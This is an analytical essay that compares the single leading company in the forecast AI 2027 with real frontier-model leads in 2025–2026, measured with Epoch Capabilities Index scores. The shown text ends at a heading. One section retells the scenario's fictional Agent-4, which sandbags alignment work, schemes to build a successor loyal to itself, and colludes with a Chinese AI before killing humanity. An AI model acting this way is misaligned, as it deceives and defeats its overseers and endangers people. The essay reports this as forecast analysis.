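# Who led frontier AI in 2025 and 2026, compared with AI 2027's single leading company

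## The lead that AI 2027 gives its fictional company

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, forecasts how artificial intelligence might develop, in the form of a month-by-month story. The story begins with the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by early 2028. It has two endings. In one, AI kills humanity in 2030, and in the other, a small committee of executives and officials keeps control.

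AI 2027 takes place almost entirely in or around a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain has the best AI in the world for almost the whole story, and much of the plot depends on that lead. The lead is therefore useful to check, and we can do so without waiting for superintelligence, by looking at whether one real company pulled away from the rest in 2025 and 2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. In 2021 he wrote a similar, shorter forecast that correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. His co-authors are the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, former head of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who works on AI hardware; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop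 exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say that they aim to predict accurately and that they are not recommending either ending.

A note added in November 2025 to the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year for human-level general AI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later. Alexander had said much the same at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the others' medians ran into the early 2030s. The team kept the story on 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

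A late arrival would therefore count little against AI 2027. An error about the company's lead would be more serious, because the lead falls in the period up to the end of 2026, which AI 2027 describes as much better grounded than the rest.

AI 2027 introduces OpenBrain in a parenthetical note in its late 2025 section. It says the company is fictional to avoid singling out a real one, and adds, "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." It gives no calculation for this estimate, which covers all other companies, American and Chinese. AI 2027 also uses a fictional name, DeepCent, for China's leading developer, because it considers several companies strong candidates for that position, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

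AI 2027 uses a fictional company, which is a reasonable courtesy but also means that it doesn't specify which real company would be ahead. It still commits to a single company holding the lead for two years.

### From Agent-0 to Agent-4

OpenBrain's first advantage is computing power. By late 2025 it has spent $100 billion on a network of datacenters equivalent to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. It trained its public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 arithmetic operations, about fifty times as many as GPT-4 required, and the new datacenters will allow training runs ten times larger than Agent-0's.

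OpenBrain's computing power gives it only a limited advantage over other American companies, which are also building giant datacenters. *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to the scenario, projects that the largest two or three developers will each hold 15–20% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain's share in 2027 is 20%. It differs from the other companies mainly in how it uses its chips. It builds its next model, Agent-1, to be especially good at AI research, and uses it internally before anyone outside the company has access.

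AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain gets as much done in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI help does not speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

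In AI 2027, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a speed-up of 1.5 in early 2026, and the company is progressing faster than its competitors. Several of the competitors' public models now match or beat Agent-0, including an open-weight one (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download). OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. In late 2026 the competitors again seem to be catching up, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-1.

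Rivals keep catching up with the model OpenBrain has released, but the lead that drives the story is in internal models, which a developer has but has not put on sale. The public sees that lead only when the company chooses. The same distinction applies to real companies. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put the true gap at more than a month because OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 for some time before o1 came out.

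AI 2027 places the Chinese company DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. China has 12% of the world's AI computing power, much of it in older or smuggled chips. China's leaders respond by merging the country's AI companies into a collective under DeepCent and sending most new chips to one enormous site beside a nuclear power plant. They also prepare to steal OpenBrain's work.

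In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. It does not release the model, officially because it is dangerous. In February Chinese intelligence steals a copy. Someone with an administrator's credentials, willingly or not, gives the thieves access to the servers, and they copy the model in about 25 pieces, one from each machine, in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage.

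OpenBrain keeps its lead after the theft of its model because, by March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped it make two major algorithmic advances and build a new model, Agent-3. Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. In July, the other American companies release models that are nearly as capable as what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they can no longer compete, so they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

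These are the gaps and speed-ups as the authors give them, with the two endings at the bottom.

| When | OpenBrain's best AI | Research speed-up (algorithms) | Who is how far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, internal | not given | All others, 3–9 months |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Rivals' public models match or beat Agent-0 |
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 | not given | DeepCent, about 6 months |
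| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | not given |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | not given |
| June–July 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | US rivals approach OpenBrain's January level |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 (DeepCent: 10) | DeepCent, 2 months |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | DeepCent, 2 months |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | not given | DeepCent, 3 months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-1 | 20 at first | Nobody; DeepCent is level |
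| February 2028, slowdown ending | Safer-3 | 200 (DeepCent: 150) | DeepCent, "close behind" |

The lead over DeepCent shrinks from six months to two and then rises to three, but the amount of progress made in a month grows. At 25 to 50 times the normal speed, two months of research on algorithms equals four to eight years at the normal pace. AI 2027 cautions against reading too much into such figures, because a company working 100 times faster also runs into diminishing returns 100 times sooner, and might use up a decade's worth of possible improvements in about five weeks.

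### The vote

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers tried to give it, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work, and their probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover.

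The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. Others object that DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, which causes a public outcry, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story forks on its 6–4 vote.

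If the vote favors racing, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which gains the trust of the company and then the government. In November, China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning. The American and Chinese AIs later make a deal with each other at both countries' expense. In mid-2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, and drones find the survivors.

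If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 off, and trains Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with the 70 times Agent-4 had reached, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share, and puts it back in the lead. OpenBrain goes on to build a superintelligence that does what the committee wants, and the committee mostly behaves well.

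### What the lead does in the story

OpenBrain's lead keeps the number of people making decisions very small. When Agent-2 is new, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 government officials and some spies know what it can do. A committee of OpenBrain managers and government representatives holds the October vote. No other AI company has a seat until the slowdown ending, when rival chief executives get seats in exchange for giving up their projects. In its summary of the plot, the AI Futures Project points out that the people who decide also stand to lose a lot of power if they choose to slow down. All of this depends on nobody else having an Agent-4, because if a second American company had one, a vote at OpenBrain would settle only what OpenBrain did.

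The lead also makes China the main rival. The researchers and executives who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that DeepCent is just two months behind, and neither side of the debate mentions the other American companies. Those companies together have about five times DeepCent's computing power, but judging by what they have released, they are about six months behind in July, while DeepCent is two months behind in August. DeepCent is closer mainly because of China's theft. The main competition is therefore between two governments, and the President can treat the other American companies as a reserve of chips.

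OpenBrain's lead also helps it pull further ahead, because its best model speeds up the research that produces the next one. The company keeps its best models for internal use, so its rivals have to work with weaker ones. By August DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2 fully in use but still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. A company that is two months behind and moving half as fast needs four months to reach the leader's current position, and by then it is four months behind. After three months the gap is three and a half months, close to the three months that AI 2027 gives for November.

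Chips account for much of the result of that calculation, so it can't be applied unchanged to American rivals with datacenters as large as OpenBrain's. AI 2027 bases OpenBrain's lead over those rivals on its better model alone. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research runs faster than its competitors' from early 2026, when the speed-up is only 1.5, and by the summer of 2027 the competitors are asking the government for help.

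*AI 2027* makes three claims about the lead that can be compared with what real companies did. First, from late 2025, every other developer should be at least three months behind the leader. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the race looks closer, with 0–2 months between the top American companies. Second, the same company should stay in front through 2025 and 2026, with rivals matching only models it has already replaced. Third, the lead should grow, or at least show signs of starting to, as the company with the best AI gets more research out of it than anyone else does. Forecasters disagree about whether such an advantage lasts.

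## How to measure one developer's lead over another

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's lead in months, but real developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. There are three sensible ways to convert a difference in scores into months, and they often give different answers for the same two companies.

Distance is the gap between two developers' best models on a particular day, expressed in months of normal frontier progress. If the best models gain 14 points a year and a rival's best model is 7 points behind, the rival is six months behind. Time to match is how long a rival takes to release a model that matches the leader's score. Time at the top is how long one developer keeps the highest-scoring model, whatever the margin.

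AI 2027's estimate that everyone else is 3–9 months behind could refer to distance or to time to match. AI 2027 also depicts one company in front for two years, which concerns time at the top. A company can spend a long time at the top with a small lead, because if it releases slightly better models slightly more often than anyone else, it can hold first place for a year without ever being more than a few weeks ahead.

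### One scale for different benchmarks

Developers don't all test their models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all score, say, 95% on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address both problems. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The number of benchmarks changes between versions. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives 41, while its mid-2026 study of leading models used more than 50.

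The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose model A has taken benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has taken benchmarks 2 and 3. Their results on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger and by how much, and with that known, their other results show how hard benchmark 3 is compared with benchmark 1. Epoch does this for all its models and benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

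expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. For example, ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating two models near 145 but poor at separating two far above it.

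Epoch estimates all of this from benchmark results, without using a model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it. A model needs at least four usable scores to get an ECI. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

Google DeepMind, which the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code. One use the paper proposes is detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress, like the one AI 2027 expects once AI automates AI research.

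### From points to months

Epoch AI calculated from its data of 1 September 2026 that the best models' ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The earlier pace was 6 points a year. Fourteen points a year is about 1.17 a month, so dividing the gap between two developers' scores by 1.17 gives the lead in months.

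The figure comes from a straight line through 13 models, each of which had the highest score to date when it came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line is a fair description, but not the only possible one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Across the ECI and two other measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the models before them, predicted best, but several accelerating curves also did well. On a fourth measure, which used only WeirdML, progress had not sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the conversion to months may not hold for other kinds of work.

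The conversion from points to months also depends on the period, because the same gap equals fewer months when scores are rising faster. From August 2023 until February 2024, GPT-4's highest-scoring rival was Anthropic's Claude Instant, 5.1 points lower. Scores were rising by 6 points a year at the time, so OpenAI was about 10 months ahead. That figure is rough, because scores that old are highly uncertain. At the current pace, the same gap would be 4.4 months.

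Epoch has scored newer models since September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scores from different editions of the index cannot be reliably compared, so the comparisons below use the September data unless they concern another edition.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

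These are the September scores for the models that matter to GPT-5's lead, with the range that Epoch gives for each.

| Release date | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 146.91 | 145.27–148.54 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | none (sets the scale) |
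| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 |

When GPT-5 came out, its nearest rival was Grok 4, 3.09 points lower. Dividing by 1.17 gives a lead of 2.6 months. By the formula above, the expected scores are 72% for GPT-5 and 58% for Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, and 59% and 53% on WeirdML. These aren't the models' actual scores, but they show roughly what a 3-point gap means.

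No rival matched GPT-5 until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days later, so the time to match was 3.4 months. OpenAI's time at the top was longer, at 216 days or about 7 months, because it had been in first place since it released o3 in April.

OpenAI's lead was 7 months by time to match and 2.6 months by distance. AI 2027's minimum of three months falls between the two, so the choice of measure can determine whether OpenAI looks like OpenBrain. The 7 months also include a period when OpenAI was barely ahead. In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4 and before OpenAI released GPT-5, OpenAI's best model was o3-pro, and the distance was 0.6 points, or about two weeks.

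Distance can also be much longer than time to match. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71. The nearest rival was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.93, a distance of 4.9 months. Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days later with Claude Fable 5. The distance is calculated as if the rival starts from its current model and improves at the normal pace, but its next model may be nearly finished. Time to match accounts for this, but nobody knows it until the rival catches up, and it depends on when companies choose to launch.

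Epoch AI found a similar disagreement when it compared open-weight models with the best closed models, which the public can't download. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind, which is nearly seven months at 1.17 points a month. But when Epoch measured how long ago the frontier had been at the open-weight models' level, the average lag was only four months. Part of the difference comes from a lenient rule. To allow for error, Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

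GPT-4 has held the highest ECI for longer than any other model. Epoch AI found that it led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1, and the median for the 17 leading models after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

Those numbers make the lead seem to change more often than it did, because Epoch counted models rather than companies. Epoch credits GPT-5 with only 61 days in the lead because OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5 Pro. AI 2027 is about a company that keeps replacing its own best model, so OpenAI's 7 months in the lead in 2025 are the better comparison. Epoch also treats any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, so GPT-4's lead may not have ended then.

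### What can go wrong

The most obvious problem is the width of the 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of Epoch's estimates of a model's capability. For the leading models of mid-2026, they extend about 3 points either way, or roughly two and a half months, which is as large as many of the leads being measured. The GPT-5 example is a relatively good case, because GPT-5 sets the scale and Grok 4's interval is narrow. But GPT-5's lead could still be anywhere from 1.2 to 4 months, so this comparison alone can't settle whether OpenAI had the three-month lead that AI 2027 requires.

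Overlapping intervals also don't show that two models are level. The two models share much of the uncertainty, because a change in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the score of every model tested on it. Epoch therefore compared open and closed models within each re-estimate.

Old scores also change, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. Epoch says that this may shift a model's score slightly even when that model has no new results, but some shifts are larger. In Epoch's data from late May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63, a distance of 2.3 months. By 1 September, GPT-5.5 Pro had risen to 161.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fallen to 154.61, increasing the distance to 6.1 months. These shifts can also change which model is first. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro when Epoch published its finding about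 GPT-4, but it is 0.8 points ahead in the September data, so the 47 days that Anthropic took to catch up appear only there.

OpenAI's "Pro" models widen some of the gaps. They use much more computing power on each answer than the standard versions and cost customers much more. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.67, 3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was 2.3 months, compared with 4.9 months for the Pro version. The standard version is a fairer guide to whose research is further along, because it is closer to what the rival was selling. But a company that wants its best AI for its own research can afford the expensive version, so there is a case for counting it in a comparison with AI 2027.

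An average also hides what a model is particularly good at. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for individual fields, which Epoch calculates from a model's results in that field alone, using the same estimates of benchmark difficulty as the general index. These scores can reverse the overall ranking. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but Lee found it 3 points behind on software engineering, at 164 to 167. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, which involves a lot of programming, so a company following its strategy might look weaker on the general index than it was at AI research.

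Some scores are probably too high, because developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks and choose which results to report. Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces selective reporting more than it reduces the effect of training for benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do more of this training. If they do, the scores understate how far behind those models are.

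The most serious limitation for a comparison with AI 2027 is that the index covers only models with enough public results. This excludes most internal models, which account for most of OpenBrain's lead. For example, the 4.9-month gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026 excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April. A developer's ECI is therefore a minimum for the capability of its best model, and the true gap between two developers could be larger or smaller than the index shows.

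### Other measures

The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) also gives each model a single score. In mid-2026 it combined ten tests of economically useful tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The index is closer than the ECI to what a business customer would want to know. In autumn 2026, one of the two indexes put OpenAI ahead and the other put Anthropic ahead. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of its index, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Safety measures can also affect a score. Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks to Anthropic's weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so its score partly reflects the weaker model's performance.

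METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This is closer to what OpenBrain needs from its AI than a quiz score is. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so GPT-5's 3-point lead over Grok 4 would mean a time horizon about one and a half times as long. The measure is least reliable for the best models. Globaia, which publishes charts of METR's results, shows the horizon reaching about 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable.

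Human-preference rankings are based on people comparing two models' answers to the same request and picking the one they prefer. WebDev Arena does this for websites. As in chess ratings, a model gains points by beating another, and gains more for beating a strong one. The rankings capture qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether a page looks good, but people may also prefer a stylish answer to a plainer, more correct one. Epoch leaves these rankings out because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

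None of these measures directly shows whether the leading model can do a researcher's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested this more directly by giving six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

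## OpenAI's long stay in first place in 2025 and Gemini 3's three weeks

OpenAI had the model with the highest ECI score on 326 of the 365 days of 2025. Google DeepMind had it on the other 39, for 16 days in the spring and 23 days in late autumn. Judged only by days in first place, OpenAI is a good match for AI 2027's OpenBrain.

The table lists each leader from the start of 2025 to February 2026, using Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. The last column shows each model's lead over its nearest rival on the day it came out, converted to time at 14 points a year.

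| In first place | Model | ECI | Nearest rival on that day | Distance (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 – 30 March 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.67 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.16 | 6.4 |
| 31 March – 15 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 144.63 | o1, 142.67 | 1.7 |
| 16 April – 9 June | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.06 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | 2.1 |
| 10 June – 6 August | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 147.51 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version, 145.84 | 1.4 |
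| 7 August – 6 October | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.00 | Grok 4, 146.91 | 2.6 |
| 7 October – 17 November | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.93 | 2.9 |
| 18 November – 10 December | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153.06 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29 | 2.4 |
| 11 December – 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.07 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | 1.7 |
| From 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.22 | Claude Opus 4.6, 154.98 | 1.1 |

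Google's spring lead may have been longer or shorter than 16 days, because sources differ on the date of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The date is 31 March in the September data but 9 April in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses scores from December 2025. Epoch's figure of 98 days for o1 implies 25 March. Google's lead therefore lasted between one and three weeks, and OpenAI was in first place for between 320 and 335 days of the year.

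### The start of the year

On January 1, 2025, OpenAI was 6.4 months ahead, well within AI 2027's range of 3 to 9 months. This figure is uncertain because Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash's score runs from 124 to 137, but even at 137, Gemini would have been 4.9 months behind o1.

DeepSeek-R1 cut the gap to 2.5 months on 20 January, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to about three weeks on 24 February. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place at the end of March.

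These scores leave out the best model OpenAI had. In December 2024, the month it released o1, OpenAI announced o3 and published some of its results, but it did not release the model until 16 April 2025. According to a review of a forecasting survey by Epoch AI, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. It raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, from 55% to 71.7%.

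If the December version of o3 was as good as the one OpenAI released in April, OpenAI was about ten months ahead at New Year and six months ahead of DeepSeek-R1 when R1 came out. Google would also lose its 16 days in first place, because o3 scores 2.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI would have led continuously for 11 months. These are upper estimates, because OpenAI had four months to improve o3 before releasing it, and Google DeepMind must also have had Gemini 2.5 Pro for a while before its customers did.

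AI 2027 was nearly finished at about this time. Its 3–9 month lead fairly described the field in January 2025, and may simply have been carried forward. By 3 April, when AI 2027 was published, Google DeepMind was in first place, going by the dates in the September data.

### From o3 to GPT-5 Pro

OpenAI regained first place with o3 and kept it for seven months, but was never as much as three months ahead. Its lead was largest in October and early November, when GPT-5 Pro was 2.9 months ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the standard GPT-5 was 2.6 months ahead. An error of 0.2 points in either GPT-5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4.5's score would be enough to push GPT-5 Pro's lead over three months.

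Time to match is a less stable measure for this period. In the September scores, no rival matched o3 until Gemini 3 Pro, 216 days later. But xAI's Grok 4 scored only 0.15 points below o3 in July, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.13 below it in September. In Epoch's December 2025 scores, Grok 4 was ahead of o3, 147.42 to 146.76, which reduces the time to match to 84 days. Whether o3's lead lasted under three months or over seven months therefore depends on Grok 4's 0.15-point gap, which is about four days of progress at the normal pace.

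### Gemini 3

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It led GPT-5 Pro by 2.8 points, or 2.4 months. That lead was typical for that year and slightly smaller than the OpenAI lead that Gemini 3 Pro ended.

Judging by the scores, OpenAI had slowed down more than Google had sped up. Google's best score rose by 7.2 points in the five and a half months between the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 6.4 at the normal pace. OpenAI's best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5's release in August and 18 November, when the frontier would normally have gained about 4. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released five days before Gemini 3 Pro, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

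Press reports at the time pointed to pre-training as a reason. This is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Google credited pre-training with part of Gemini 3's improvement, which surprised many people in the industry, who thought that companies had nearly exhausted the gains from it. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported rumors that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs that year had produced models no better than the previous ones. The Decoder, drawing on a report by the technology news site The Information, described similar trouble during the development of GPT-5, when improvements stopped working as OpenAI made the model larger. Rumors are weak evidence, but these are consistent with OpenAI's flat scores from August to November.

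Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, six days after Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 149.97, level with GPT-5 and 2.6 months behind Gemini 3 Pro. For the rest of November, OpenAI was behind Google and no longer clearly ahead of Anthropic.

### The alarm at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned his staff in November that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds". The Decoder reported that he praised Google's work on pre-training and said OpenAI would catch up. He wanted the company to keep making very ambitious bets, even if that left it "temporarily behind in the current regime". According to The Decoder, these bets probably included automating AI research. Altman told most of the research team to stay focused on superintelligence.

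That is close to OpenBrain's strategy, but on 1 December, two weeks after Gemini 3's release, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo, putting more of OpenAI's effort into improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources and reported, citing The Information, that Altman wanted staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous AI agents. Kahn and colleagues found that OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks, longer than its earlier ones, which were responses to rivals such as DeepSeek and Anthropic. The company attributed the extra length to the holidays.

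An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the mood at OpenAI was focused and not panicked, and that the company had been getting distracted. Much of OpenAI's worry was about customers. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, though OpenAI disputed these figures and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Ten days after the memo, Altman said in an interview that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared," as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google’s Gemini 3*.

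Still, OpenAI's reaction shows how vulnerable it thought it was. After seven months in first place, it fell 2.4 months behind and within two weeks was postponing agents to defend its main product. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep its best people on AI research because no rival threatens it.

### GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI had started building it before Gemini 3 Pro came out, though the release looked like an answer to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been working on it for many months. Outside companies had also been testing it for several weeks, so, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, OpenAI must have finished it before Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman also said in the memo that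 OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

If "several weeks" means three or more, testers had GPT-5.2 at about the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google may then have led OpenAI's best internal model only very briefly, or not at all. But Google also had Gemini 3 for some time before releasing it, and nobody outside the two companies knows which model was finished first. The 23 days between the two launches are therefore a poor guide to how far apart the companies' research was.

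Public scores also move unevenly. GPT-5.1 scored 149.63 in mid-November, and the standard GPT-5.2 scored 153.31 four weeks later. That 3.68-point gain equals just over three months of normal progress, and it followed three months in which OpenAI's score had hardly changed.

By the September 2026 scores, the standard GPT-5.2 was 0.25 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, equivalent to less than a week of progress. GPT-5.2 Pro was 2 points ahead, or 1.7 months. But Epoch's December 2025 index still had Gemini 3 Pro first at 153.99, followed by Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.2 third at 152.03. Epoch had not yet included GPT-5.2 Pro. If those scores had stood and GPT-5.2 Pro had been left out, Google would probably have kept first place until 5 February, for 79 days instead of 23. The three-week figure is therefore a fragile finding that depends on later scores.

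### 5 February 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model on 5 February 2026 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*.

GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI presented as a coding agent, scored 156.22. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, which put it about one month behind. Almost all of Epoch's interval for Opus 4.6 (153.3 to 156.6) falls inside its interval for GPT-5.3 Codex (153.7 to 159.7). OpenAI was probably ahead, but by too little for a customer to notice.

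Without GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's best model that day would have been GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 0.09 points, or about two days, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was 1.4 months ahead of the standard GPT-5.2. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 154.61, and the three companies' best models were then within about six weeks of each other.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is moving faster than its competitors by this point because of Agent-1. In reality, the leading company was 1.1 months ahead, down from 2.9 months in October.

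### How the authors graded their prediction

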